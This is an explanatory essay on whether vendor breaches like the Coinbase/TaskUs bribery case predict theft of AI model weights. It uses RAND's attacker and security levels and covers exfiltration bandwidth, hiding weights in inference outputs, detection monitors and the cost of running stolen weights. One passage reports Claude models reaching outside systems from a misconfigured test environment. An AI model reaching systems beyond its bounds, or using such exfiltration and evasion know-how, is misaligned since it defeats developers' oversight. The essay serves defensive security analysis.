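# Whether financially motivated vendor breaches predict risks to AI model weights

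## What does it mean for a vendor breach to predict the theft of model weights?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Producing them takes long, expensive training, but anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for download (open weights). Others keep them closed and sell access to the model through an app or a programming interface. Theft is a concern only for closed weights, because open weights are already free to download.

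The American research institute RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, singled out weights for protection because they are the product of most of what a developer spends on a model. It cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief avoids those costs but still needs hardware for inference, which means running the trained model to produce outputs. The thief also needs to know the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, though RAND thought a thief might work this out from the weights. The developer Anthropic gave another reason for concern in a May 2025 report on its own safeguards, which is that someone who runs a stolen model on outside hardware escapes the developer's monitoring and restrictions.

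A vendor is an outside firm or contractor with access to a company's data, systems or premises. In a vendor breach, an attacker gains unauthorised access to the company's data or systems through the vendor's staff, credentials, software or machines. Many of these attackers are financially motivated, meaning they seek money through fraud, extortion or resale. For example, criminals paid outsourced support agents of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase to copy customer records. State services (intelligence or military bodies and the groups that work for them) steal for national purposes. AI developers have vendors too, which raises the question of how far the long record of criminal vendor breaches can be used to forecast the theft of model weights.

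### Which vendors hold weights

Most of an AI developer's vendors never have a copy of the model weights. Support staff need customer records to answer questions about accounts and bills. Data labellers write, rank and correct training examples, and they use the model by chatting with it. This can happen on a very large scale, as the title of The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* indicates. A thief who took over one of those contractors' accounts could have used a less restricted model, which has some value, but would not have had the weights. Software suppliers usually don't hold the weights either, although their code may run on machines that do.

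Outside testers are a less obvious case, because they often get unusual access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cyber safeguards, reached real computer systems from a third party's misconfigured evaluation environment. A tester can do such work by sending the model prompts and reading its outputs while the weights stay with the developer. Testers may also receive confidential documents. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the independent evaluator METR received the unredacted report and other materials from Anthropic. A break-in at such a firm could be embarrassing and even dangerous without the firm having any weights to steal.

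Cloud and inference hosts are different because they own the machines that run the model, and a machine must load a model's weights to run it. According to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, Amazon's Bedrock service deploys outside developers' models within Amazon's cloud, in a dedicated account for each developer that the developer cannot enter. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* covers closed models from OpenAI as well as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. AWS describes the service's data security as "zero operator access", which may limit what Amazon's staff can do, but the models still run on Amazon's machines.

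Customers sometimes hold a copy of the weights, as a host does. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that OpenAI's o3 was running on its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network. Keating (2026), in *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, wrote that an OpenAI representative brought the weights in locked metal briefcases, with armed security, according to a passage that van der Weij quoted on the forum LessWrong. RAND had included such arrangements, which it called "on-premises deployment", among five settings in which weights need protection. In this setting, a separate organisation runs the model independently. The other four are training, research, the developer's internal use, and public access through a programming interface.

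Habryka (2025), in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argued that a developer's weight security is at most as good as that of its compute providers. He inferred from the wide availability of Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds that the weights sit in many of their data centres, and he thought a team at one of those companies could extract them if a senior executive wanted it to. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applies the same protections in all its deployment environments, and declined to discuss particular partners. Habryka took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own people, while a colleague of Clinton's thought the term naturally covered people at a host with authorised access, and doubted that there were thousands of them. Habryka had no inside knowledge of the hosts' security,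 and his charge that Anthropic was breaking its own policy depends on his definition of "insiders". His general point doesn't depend on that definition, because if a host has usable weights on its machines, a good enough attack on the host could reach them whatever the developer does in its own offices.

### Three things a breach record might predict

The claim that vendor breaches predict the theft of model weights could mean that criminals will break into AI developers through their vendors about as often as they break into ordinary companies that way, which is fairly often. It could also mean that whoever goes after the weights will use the bribed contractors, stolen passwords and tampered software familiar from past cases. A stronger version is that attackers who get in through an AI developer's vendor will leave with weights, just as attackers elsewhere left with customer records.

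Any one of the claims about how often breaches happen, how attackers get in and what they take can be true while the other two are false. Suppose criminals breach AI developers' vendors every month but always take billing records, while the rare thief who wants weights gets in through an unpatched server of the developer's own. Then only the frequency matches other industries. Or suppose a state service makes the only attempt on the weights in ten years, starting by bribing a support contractor, and gives up halfway. A forecaster who studied criminal methods would have been right about the way in but badly wrong about how often it happens and what is taken. Or suppose vendor breaches at AI developers are very rare, and in the only one that occurs, someone walks into a host's data centre, a method with little criminal precedent, and copies the weights. Then only the claim about what is taken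 is true.

With customer data, the way in and the thing taken are nearly the same, so the distinction is easy to miss. A support agent can already see customer records, so an attacker who bribes the agent needs little further access. But the vendor who is easiest to bribe usually has no direct access to model weights.

### From attempt to theft

A theft of weights requires four things to happen in order. Somebody has to try. The attempt has to produce a foothold, the first access from which an attacker works towards something more valuable. The attacker then has to get from the foothold to the weights, and finally has to copy them out of the owner's systems, which security people call exfiltration. Written as probabilities over some period, such as a year:

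P(theft) = P(attempt) × P(foothold, given an attempt) × P(reaching the weights, given a foothold) × P(copying them out, given that the attacker has reached them)

An attempt here means an attack by someone who would take the weights if they could reach them. Many criminals who breach vendors for customer data would not, so a count of vendor breaches is at best an upper estimate of attempts. Anthropic's 2025 report divides the later part of the sequence in much the same way, into initial compromise, then "lateral movement or permission elevation", then "target acquisition and exfiltration".

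An attacker's foothold can be far from the target. RAND gives the example of LastPass, a company that stores people's passwords, where the breach began on an employee's personal computer through a flaw in media software that the software's maker had fixed more than two years earlier. RAND rates attack methods from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high) and counts a method as successful if it moves the attacker closer to the weights, even when the attacker would need other methods to finish the job. A high rating therefore means that a step is feasible, not that theft is likely.

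Footholds can be much more common than thefts, as an example with invented numbers shows. Each year, a developer has a 90% chance of facing one attempt on its weights through a vendor, and the attempt has a 50% chance of yielding a foothold. From the foothold, the attacker has a 2% chance of reaching the weights, and then a 20% chance of copying them out. The chance of a foothold that year is 0.9 × 0.5, or 45%, and the chance of theft is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.18%. Over ten such years, the developer should expect four or five footholds and would have about a 98% chance of never losing its weights.

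If the vendor is instead an inference host with the weights on its own machines, the chance of getting from foothold to weights might be 50% rather than 2%. The yearly chance of theft would then be 4.5%, 25 times as high, even though the number of footholds is the same. Someone who only counted breaches would miss this difference between the two developers.

Frequency still matters. RAND points out that when many attempts are likely, the chance that at least one succeeds is higher than the chance for any single attempt. In the original example, each attempt has a 0.2% chance of ending in theft (0.5 × 0.02 × 0.2). If attackers made fifty independent attempts in a year, the chance of at least one theft would be 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or roughly 9.5%. Real attempts are not independent, because they face the same defences, and defences that stopped the first forty attackers will probably stop the next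 few. The true figure would then be lower, unless the attackers learn from one another.

The calculation also has to be done separately, with different numbers, for each kind of attacker. Criminals may try often and seldom get far, while a state service may try once and be very good at every later step. Separate calculations require some way of grading attackers.

### RAND's grades of attacker and defence

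RAND's 2024 report sorts attacking operations into five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, according to the people, time, money and access behind them. Much of the field now uses these levels. The resource figures are rough equivalents, and each level includes the abilities of those below it. The report also defines five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each of which should stop attackers at the OC level with the same number.

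| Grade | Size of the operation | Typical attackers | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some security expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; experienced hackers making wholly untargeted attacks | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000, with personal attack infrastructure | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | SL2: can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
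| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million, with major attack infrastructure; or an insider with far fewer resources but significant access | Crime syndicates, well-resourced terrorist organisations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3: can likely thwart crime syndicates or insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources such as legal cover | Many leading state-sponsored groups and foreign intelligence agencies | SL4: can likely thwart most standard operations by such institutions |
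| OC5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

The wording for SL5 is noticeably more cautious than the rest, and in 2024 RAND wrote that achieving SL5 was not yet possible.

The grades measure attackers' capacity, regardless of motive. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, describes a range from opportunistic, financially driven criminals to nation-states. In practice, most financially motivated attackers belong in OC1 to OC3, but a highly skilled group on a low-priority job counts as OC2, whoever employs it. RAND's feasibility ratings also assume that the attacker wants the weights, so they can help with the later steps of the chain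 but don't estimate how many criminals would want to try.

Vendor bribery does not quite fit either type of attacker in OC3. The outside groups start with no access to the organisation, while the insiders have access but little money or expertise. A syndicate that pays a vendor's employee has an outsider's resources and a small part of an insider's access. RAND's list of 38 attack methods does include both "Bribes and cooperation" and "Vendors with access to information", and an attacker can combine them.

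The ratings reflect expert opinion in 2024, when RAND warned that the feasibility of some methods might change substantially. The levels are still in use. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the industry reach security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" once models pass certain capability thresholds. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out requirements for the top level and credits RAND for the term.

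RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) extended the framework from weights to algorithmic secrets, the techniques and design know-how behind a model. It kept the five attacker grades but set separate security levels for these secrets, so a developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its algorithmic secrets. It lists 44 attack methods, most of them from the 2024 report. A developer can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but algorithmic secrets are spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories, and a thief may need only a short written description. A vendor that holds no weights can still hold some of these secrets, so an ordinary vendor breach threatens them more directly than it threatens the weights.

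## How do criminals profit from customer data taken through a vendor?

Whether criminals who breach vendors would also go after model weights depends partly on how they make money now. The breach that Coinbase disclosed on 15 May 2025 is an unusually detailed example, because the company, its contractor, several reporters, customers who sued and a self-described hacker have all described it. Their accounts are not equally reliable. Coinbase reported its figures for victims and costs in filings to regulators and investors. Most of the figures for bribes come from a complaint that customers filed against TaskUs, the outsourcing firm whose staff took some of the data, and TaskUs says the allegations have no merit.

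### Bribing the support agents

*Inside the $400 million Coinbase breach* (Weiss and Roberts, 2025) reported that TaskUs, a Texas company, had supplied Coinbase with customer service staff since 2017. Some of these staff worked in Indore, India, and could open customers' accounts in Coinbase's support software. According to Coinbase's *Protecting Our Customers* (2025), criminals used cash offers to persuade a small group of overseas agents to copy data from that software. Coinbase's security chief said that all of the agents involved worked in India (Smith, 2025, *Headaches at Coinbase*).

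The agents earned little. An unnamed source told Weiss and Roberts that TaskUs paid its workers in India $500 to $700 a month ($6,000 to $8,400 a year). Sephton's *8 Shocking Claims from Coinbase Data Breach Lawsuit* reports a lower figure from the complaint: $4,000 to $6,000 a year for entry-level staff, against about $43,000 for similar work in the United States. The complaint also alleges that the criminals paid $200 for each picture of customer data. Across these wage estimates, one picture would have earned an agent between nine and eighteen days' pay.

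Copying the data took no technical skill. Former TaskUs employees told Reuters that the firm had caught a woman in Indore photographing her work computer with her own phone, according to Claims Journal's *Sources Say Coinbase Breach Linked to Customer Data Leak in India* (2025). Software that watches for downloads or file transfers won't detect such photographs. TaskUs banned phones at desks, but according to the complaint, its safeguards were "largely unenforced". The complaint also alleges that the woman's phone held data on more than 10,000 Coinbase customers and that she took as many as 200 pictures on some days, according to Weiss's *Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (2025).

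TaskUs says it found two agents who took part, while the complaint alleges that dozens or even hundreds did, including team leaders and managers. TaskUs dismissed 226 people in Indore in January 2025, and the plaintiffs say it did so because it couldn't tell who was involved. That would explain the dismissals, but so would caution or the loss of the client's trust.

TaskUs also said that the same campaign had reached several other firms serving Coinbase. A person familiar with the incident told Weiss and Roberts much the same, adding that some of the other attempts had succeeded and that the stolen data varied from firm to firm. If so, the criminals could approach agents at several firms until enough of them agreed, and didn't depend on a weakness at any one vendor.

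The complaint's figures for the alleged bribes are hard to reconcile. At $200 a picture, 200 pictures in a day would have cost the criminals $40,000. If each picture showed one customer, the 10,000 customers on the woman's phone would have cost them $2 million. Yet the complaint alleges that TaskUs employees received a total of "half-a-million dollars or more". A picture might have shown several customers, the criminals might not have paid for every picture, or the true total might be much higher than half a million. The complaint supports the view that the bribes were very large compared with the agents' wages, but it doesn't give a reliable total.

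### What the agents could and could not take

Coinbase told regulators in Maine that the breach affected 69,461 people, according to The Record's *Nearly 70,000 impacted by Coinbase breach involving $20 million ransom demand*. That was less than 1% of the customers who traded in a typical month. The criminals got names, addresses, phone numbers, email addresses, dates of birth, the last four digits of Social Security numbers, partly hidden bank account numbers and images of passports and driving licences. They also got account balances, transaction histories and some of the internal documents and training material that support agents used.

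The criminals took what the support agents could see, which did not include passwords, login codes or private keys. Private keys, the secret numbers that authorise transfers of cryptocurrency, would have been far more valuable, since a thief who has them can move the money without anyone's help.

Coinbase dates the start of the breach to December 2024. According to a passage of the complaint quoted by BeInCrypto, criminals began approaching TaskUs employees earlier that year, and the first agent agreed to sell data by September. One plaintiff says he received a fraudulent call in October 2024 from someone who knew about his recent transactions. The call would support the earlier date if the caller's information came from TaskUs, but it could have come from elsewhere.

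### Turning records into money

The records gave no control over anyone's funds, so the criminals pretended to be Coinbase to get customers to send the money themselves. In the October call, the caller discussed transactions the customer had made a few weeks before and confirmed his contact details. The customer came to believe the call was real, opened a new wallet and moved his funds into the criminals' control. Coinbase's *Notice of Data Breach*, sent to the people affected, says attackers want this kind of information "to appear credible".

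Account data is well suited to phone scams in which criminals pose as the company. The caller can use balances to decide which customers to target, and can sound legitimate by citing transactions that a stranger shouldn't know about.

A criminal case in New York suggests how much criminals can make by impersonating a company to its customers. The Brooklyn District Attorney's Office charged a 23-year-old man with stealing nearly $16 million from about 100 Coinbase users, an average of around $160,000 each. Prosecutors allege that he posed as a Coinbase representative, warned users that a hacker was threatening their assets and persuaded them to transfer their money to a new wallet, which he then emptied. He allegedly laundered the proceeds through gambling sites and online services that swap and mix cryptocurrency. He is not known to have used the TaskUs records, so these figures don't measure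 the profits from that breach.

The people who bribed the agents could leave the calls to others. A person who said he was one of the hackers told Weiss and Roberts that his team had recruited the agents and collected the data, then passed it to others who were good at impersonation, and that the groups had agreed to split the proceeds. He described them as part of "the Comm", a loose network of teenagers and people in their twenties who organise on the messaging services Telegram and Discord. Nobody has confirmed his identity. But two security researchers who had spoken with him found him credible, and Coinbase did not deny that the emails and account details he showed the reporters were genuine. His account also matches what the cryptocurrency investigator Sergio Garcia had seen in other scams. If it is right, a group that could obtain customer records already had partners who knew how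 to turn them into cash.

Weiss and Roberts noted that members of the Comm often want attention or excitement as well as money, and that they compete over who can steal the most. Profit may therefore not explain everything they do, but competing over money would still push them towards things they can sell or use quickly.

### How much the crime made

The total amount the criminals took is not public. When Coinbase disclosed the breach, it estimated in a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission that it would spend $180 million to $400 million on fixing the damage and reimbursing customers. The complaint wrongly treats the upper figure as an estimate of what customers lost to the criminals, though it also includes the company's own costs.

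Later filings replaced the estimate with actual spending. Coinbase's *Q2 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) recorded $307 million in expenses from the theft in that quarter. Its annual report, reproduced in Board Cybersecurity's *Coinbase Global, Inc. 10-K Cybersecurity GRC* (2026), lists $311.2 million in cash payments during 2025. That is roughly $4,500 per affected person, but the losses were surely very uneven, since many of those people may never have sent the criminals anything.

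The $311.2 million combines voluntary reimbursements with direct legal costs, so it doesn't measure the criminals' income. It may overstate their income because it includes the legal costs. It may also leave out some of their income, because Coinbase offered to reimburse only retail customers who had sent money before the announcement as a direct result of the breach.

Even so, the crime almost certainly made a lot of money. If only a tenth of the $311.2 million replaced money that customers had sent to the criminals, the criminals took in about $31 million. That is about 60 times the $500,000 that the complaint gives as the minimum for the bribes, and it would still be more than 15 times as much if the bribes had come to $2 million. Bribery was a cheap way to get the data, although the criminals had other expenses, such as laundering.

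### The demand for $20 million

On 11 May 2025, the criminals demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep the theft quiet. The company had noticed contractors looking at data without a business reason in previous months, but said it realised only then that the incidents were part of one campaign. It refused to pay. On 15 May it announced the breach, promised to reimburse customers and offered a $20 million reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction.

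Extortion gave the criminals a second chance to profit from records they had already used. The agents involved had already lost their jobs, but the criminals needed no further access to Coinbase or TaskUs. They offered to keep the breach secret in exchange for money. Coinbase made that offer worthless by disclosing the breach itself, though it also had to accept bad publicity and a large bill. A company more afraid of disclosure might have paid.

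The refusal didn't stop anyone who still had a copy of the records from using them, although Coinbase's warnings should have made customers harder to fool. Some customers also feared kidnapping or robbery, because a list of cryptocurrency owners with their home addresses and balances could help criminals choose victims.

Some of the risk of arrest fell on the customer service agents. In December 2025, Coinbase's chief executive said that a former agent had been arrested in India (Bloomberg, *Coinbase Says Former Agent Arrested In India Over Exchange Hack*, 2025). An agent's employer knows their name and where they work, while the person paying the bribes may be in another country and known only by a username.

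### Four conditions that made the data worth stealing

The Coinbase breach paid because of who handled the data and what a thief could do with it. Four conditions held, and they can be checked for any other target:

1. Low-paid staff at a vendor need the asset for their ordinary work. The agents could open customer records because they couldn't have done their jobs otherwise. The criminals therefore had no need to break into a computer system, and a bribe that was small for them was large for the agents.

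2. Each small piece of the asset has value alone. One customer's record was enough for one fraudulent call. When TaskUs caught the agent with the phone, it could prevent further copying, but the records she had already sold were still useful.

3. A thief can use the asset at once and without special equipment. The criminals needed a phone, a convincing caller and a way to launder cryptocurrency, and people in their network already had all of these.

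4. The thief can also extort the owner. Coinbase had reasons to want the theft kept secret, so the criminals could ask it for money as well as defrauding its customers.

The first condition concerns how hard the asset is to get, and the other three concern what it is worth afterwards. If an asset fails the first, criminals need more skill, more money or a better-placed insider, but they may still try if the reward is high enough. If it fails the second, an interrupted theft is much less useful, so an owner who catches the thief halfway may lose little. If it fails the third, the thief has to find a buyer or obtain equipment, and either one takes time and adds to the risk of getting caught.

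The fourth condition, the owner's willingness to pay, mattered least at Coinbase. The company paid no ransom, but the fraud could still have been very profitable. If an asset is hard to use or sell, though, extortion might be the main way to make money from it, and this condition would matter much more.

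## How does copying model weights differ from copying customer records?

Model weights largely fail to meet the first three of the four conditions that made Coinbase's data worth stealing. Hardly anyone at a vendor needs to open them for ordinary work, a fragment is worth little, and running them takes expensive hardware. These differences from customer records are large at the vendors criminals usually attack, but much smaller at the few that run the models.

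### Who needs to open the file

A support agent has to read a customer's record to use it, but someone who uses a model never has to read its weights, because a server loads them and returns only the output. RAND noted in 2024 that most uses of weights don't require "flexible read access to the full weights", so a developer can let staff run the model through an interface that makes the weights hard to copy. Far more employees need to know the model's architecture than need to read its weights, since researchers and engineers work on the architecture directly.

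According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), an employee who needs the weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get approval from a second person, and the permission expires after a limited time. A criminal who bribed one such employee would still have to fool or bribe the person who approves the request.

Developers can also keep weights in fewer kinds of places than customer records. RAND's second security level already requires them to store weights only on servers, never on laptops. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say this rule eliminates whole categories of attack. In December 2023, Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat that he spent almost half his time thinking about protecting "that one file", which was about a terabyte.

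A support agent can copy customer records by photographing a screen, but model weights are too large to copy this way. If a screen shows 5,000 characters at a time, each photograph captures 2,500 bytes of a weights file in hexadecimal. Copying a one-terabyte model would take 400 million photographs, or nearly 5,500 years at 200 a day, the highest rate alleged against the TaskUs agent.

### What half a model is worth

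Half a model is much less useful to a thief than half a set of customer records. A model passes text through layers in order, and each layer works on what the earlier ones produced. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 93 layers, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. A thief who ran only the first half of them would get gibberish as output.

Some gaps in a copy of the weights would do less harm than others. All but one of K3's layers contain 896 sub-networks called experts, and the model uses 16 of them for each token (a word or piece of a word). A copy missing a few experts would probably still work, but less well.

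If a developer stops a theft after 40% of the weights have been copied, the thief therefore probably has little they can run, unless they can come back for the rest. But the thief may still learn something from the partial copy, since weights can reveal some of the techniques used to make them, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out.

### How long the weights take to move

The size of a weights file depends on how many parameters (learned numbers) the model has and how many bits each one takes up. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2* (2025) describes a model with one trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. Copying that much data takes about 22 hours at 100 megabits per second, or about 93 days at 1 megabit per second.

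One byte per parameter is only a round figure. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses an average of about 4.5 bits for each, so its file is 1.56 terabytes, according to Runpod, which rents out graphics processors (GPUs). A one-trillion-parameter model stored as compactly would take up 0.56 terabytes.

The table compares these files with the records of the 69,461 people affected by the Coinbase breach. It assumes 2 kilobytes of text per person, and the second row adds a megabyte per person for a picture of an identity document.

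| What the thief copies | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 100 megabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records, text only | 0.14 GB | 0.1 seconds | 11 seconds | 19 minutes |
| Customer records with identity documents | 70 GB | 56 seconds | 1.5 hours | 6 days |
| One trillion parameters at 4.5 bits | 0.56 TB | 7.5 minutes | 12.5 hours | 52 days |
| One trillion parameters at one byte | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 22 hours | 93 days |
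| Kimi K3 | 1.56 TB | 21 minutes | 35 hours | 145 days |

A large file is slow to steal only if someone has limited outbound bandwidth. Speeds around 10 gigabits a second are realistic in a data centre, and Runpod tells its customers to expect the K3 download to take between 20 minutes and an hour.

This is why developers limit outgoing traffic. Anthropic put what it called preliminary limits on the flow of data out of the systems that hold its weights. It expects to lower them until even a thief who had taken over much of its network would find it very difficult to finish copying the weights before somebody noticed. The same limit does very little to protect customer records, because even at 1 megabit a second, the text of the Coinbase records could be copied in minutes.

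A developer can't set the limit too low, because a server that answers users has to send the answers out. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) gives a typical volume of hundreds of gigabytes a day. Even 300 gigabytes a day averages 28 megabits a second, far above the slowest speed in the table. An attacker who controlled the server could try to hide the weights inside ordinary responses. The researchers estimate that this would take roughly one day for a one-terabyte model with about a terabyte of traffic a day.

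Their defence is to check whether the model would have produced each response. In tests on open-weight models of 3 to 30 billion parameters, the check left an attacker less than 0.5% of the capacity to hide data in the largest model's responses, which would stretch a one-day theft to more than 200 days. They argue that a theft lasting days or weeks gives the developer's security team a chance to step in, and that one lasting months or years may deliver a model that is no longer worth having. Nobody has shown publicly that the check works as well on a model the size of K3.

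Thieves can also compress the weights file. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) warns that this makes the file's size less of a protection, and recommends strict upload limits as one of the most straightforward defences.

Thieves who breached Mercor, a vendor that supplies AI developers with training data, said they had taken about four terabytes. That is more than any of the files in the table and two and a half times the size of K3. At 100 megabits a second, that much data takes less than four days to move. If the claim is true, size alone does not stop criminals, at least at a vendor that doesn't limit or watch its outgoing traffic closely. The theft is not quite comparable to copying weights, because the thieves could have used whatever documents and recordings they had copied even if someone had cut them off partway.

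### What a thief needs to run the model

RAND estimated in 2024 that inference cost less than $5 per million tokens. Models and hardware have changed a great deal since then. Developers of the leading closed models don't publish the models' sizes, so Moonshot AI's K3 is the best public guide to what a thief would need in 2026. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot's paper on the model, ranked it behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, then the strongest closed models, and ahead of the other models tested.

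The first requirement is memory. To run at a useful speed, the whole model has to fit in the fast memory of a group of connected GPUs. Eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips have 2,304 gigabytes, which is enough for K3's 1,561 gigabytes and some working space. Eight of the slightly older B200s have 1,536 gigabytes, which is slightly too little. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the makers of a widely used program for running models, gives the minimum as 16 chips of that generation. Hyperstack, another firm that rents out GPUs, ran K3 on 32 of the much older H100s.

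Runpod rents out the eight B300s for $71.92 an hour, or about $52,000 for 30 days and $630,000 for a year. Hyperstack's 32 H100s cost $64 an hour. These small set-ups are suitable for testing or for a few users at a time, and Moonshot AI recommends 64 or more chips for serving K3 properly. A year's rent for either set-up fits within the $1 million budget that RAND attributes to a crime syndicate. The need for this hardware therefore rules out criminals who have only a phone and a list of names, but not organised crime.

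Running a model for one person is also very inefficient. vLLM reports that K3 can produce up to 370 tokens a second for a single user on 16 of NVIDIA's GB300 chips. If those chips cost twice what Runpod charges for eight B300s, a thief working alone would pay $144 an hour for 1.33 million tokens, or about $108 per million. Moonshot AI sells the same output for $15 per million, about a seventh of that, because it can run many users' requests together on the same chips.

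A thief would also need software to run the model. Someone who downloads K3 gets free programs, settings and instructions along with it, and Runpod says an ordinary customer can go from an empty account to a working model in about an hour. Setup is that quick because vLLM's engineers had already redesigned how their program stores and reuses earlier parts of a conversation, written new low-level code for the chips, and reproduced K3's exact prompt format. A thief with the weights of a closed model would have to do some of this work without instructions, or steal the developer's own code as well. RAND thinks a thief might be able to work out the architecture from the weights, which suggests that good engineers could do this work. They could also settle for a version much slower than vLLM's.

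### Losing value and undoing the loss

Some details in customer records lose value faster than others. An account balance or a list of recent transactions helps a fraudulent caller for perhaps a few months, while a name and date of birth stay correct for life. The owner can't recover the stolen copies, but can make them less useful by warning customers, as Coinbase did, or by issuing new account numbers.

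A stolen model keeps working as well as it did on the day of the theft, but it becomes less valuable to the thief as better models are released for anyone to download. Once Moonshot AI released K3's weights on 27 July 2026, a thief had little reason to pay for hardware to run a worse stolen model. The best closed models were still worth stealing that day, but later open models will overtake those too. A theft that takes 145 days therefore uses up a good part of the model's useful life.

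A developer cannot cancel stolen weights the way a bank can cancel a stolen account number. Releasing a better model lowers the price the stolen copy would sell for, but the copy keeps all of its capabilities. RAND wrote in 2024 that at least one of the most capable models of its time, and arguably two, had already leaked irreversibly.

This matters most if the model can help someone do serious harm. Anthropic's main worry in 2025 was that a thief could hold long, repeated conversations about biological weapons with an unmonitored copy. It also thought that a user with the weights could probably remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further. Reimbursing the victims, as Coinbase did, would not remedy that kind of loss.

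### Outside organisations that hold weights

Model weights differ less from customer records when an outside organisation has its own copy of the weights. In October 2023, OpenAI said it did not distribute the weights of its proprietary models to anyone except Microsoft, according to VentureBeat. Los Alamos and Amazon have since received closed OpenAI models.

People at these hosts have a different kind of access from a support agent's. In the comments on *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Habryka estimated that 2,000 to 3,000 people would count as insiders if the term included everyone with access to the machines that process Claude's weights. He had expected 50 to 100. An Anthropic employee replied that someone who can log in to such a machine would probably still find it quite difficult to get the weights out, and that even people with permission to use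 weights may be unable to take them elsewhere. A host may have several barriers between access to a machine and copying the weights, though outsiders can't check how well they work.

Habryka was more concerned about the host companies. He put the chance at about 6% that Amazon, Google or Microsoft would consider it worth the risk to try to steal a competitor's weights within the next year. The entrepreneur Max Hodak thought this absurd, since the harm to Microsoft from getting caught would far outweigh any gain, and executives could go to prison. Hodak's argument is strong for a company acting as a whole but weaker for one engineer with debts, who is closer to the people the Coinbase criminals looked for.

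Limits on outgoing traffic also help less against someone with physical access to the machines. A terabyte fits on a portable drive, and the weights of o3 reportedly reached Los Alamos in briefcases. When a model runs on a customer's premises, the customer controls the building and the network, so the developer depends on the customer's security. An ordinary company running a model on its own servers would probably not guard them as well as a nuclear weapons laboratory does.

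Customers' fine-tuned models are a different exception. A company can take an open-weight model, train it further on its own data (fine-tuning) and pay a host to run the result. Runpod, for example, allows this on the machines it rents out. The new weights are private, but companies often store them as a small set of changes to the original model, which may be only a gigabyte or so. A thief needs to copy only those changes, because the original is free to download. Copying one gigabyte takes 80 seconds at 100 megabits a second and a little over two hours at 1 megabit a second.

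Copying a model fine-tuned from open weights is almost as easy as copying a customer database. The loss is limited because most of the model's ability was already freely available. The thief gains what the company added, such as skill at a particular job or traces of the private data used in training. Stolen changes to a closed model would be useless without that model's original weights.

### Using a model and learning how to make one

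Criminals can use a model without its weights by stealing the password or access key for a paid AI service and charging their use to the victim's account, which security researchers call LLMjacking. The developer supplies the hardware, so the thief avoids the $72 an hour and the engineering work. Someone who wants help writing fraudulent emails is better off with this access than with a terabyte of weights. But the developer can see what the thief is doing and cancel the key at any time. A thief with extensive access could also collect the model's outputs and train another model on them (distillation), which copies some of the original's abilities without copying its weights.

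Knowledge of how a developer trained its model is a separate asset from the weights. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, with no further research, while a stolen technique can improve every model the thief trains from then on. Using the technique requires chips, data and engineers, but a thief who lacked these could sell it to someone who had them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that, between 2012 and 2023, better techniques halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A rival that learned several such techniques early could save a lot of money.

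These secrets can be tiny. Experts at RAND's workshop said that some of the most important ideas in the field could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Someone with a phone could also photograph a training method in an afternoon. A 50-kilobyte document, long enough to describe a training method in detail, takes less than half a second to send over a 1-megabit-per-second connection. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026), which develops a way of monitoring a model's responses for hidden data, says that leaks slow enough to escape detection could still carry small secrets, even where they would be too slow to carry most of a model's weights.

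## Could a criminal make money from a stolen model?

A criminal who has copied a closed model's weights could sell the file, demand money from the developer, charge other people to use the model, or use it to commit further crimes. Someone who only wants to profit from AI can steal paid access to a model instead of its weights.

### Selling the weights

The likely buyers are rival developers, states and well-funded criminal groups, which can afford the hardware to run the model. The seller needs only somewhere to store the file and a way to reach buyers anonymously.

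The seller also has to convince a buyer that the goods are real. In a 1962 essay on invention, the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that buyers can't judge what a piece of information is worth without seeing it, but no longer need to pay once they have seen it. This problem is acute for a stolen training method, because explaining the method gives it to the buyer, but without an explanation the buyer has only a stranger's word that it works.

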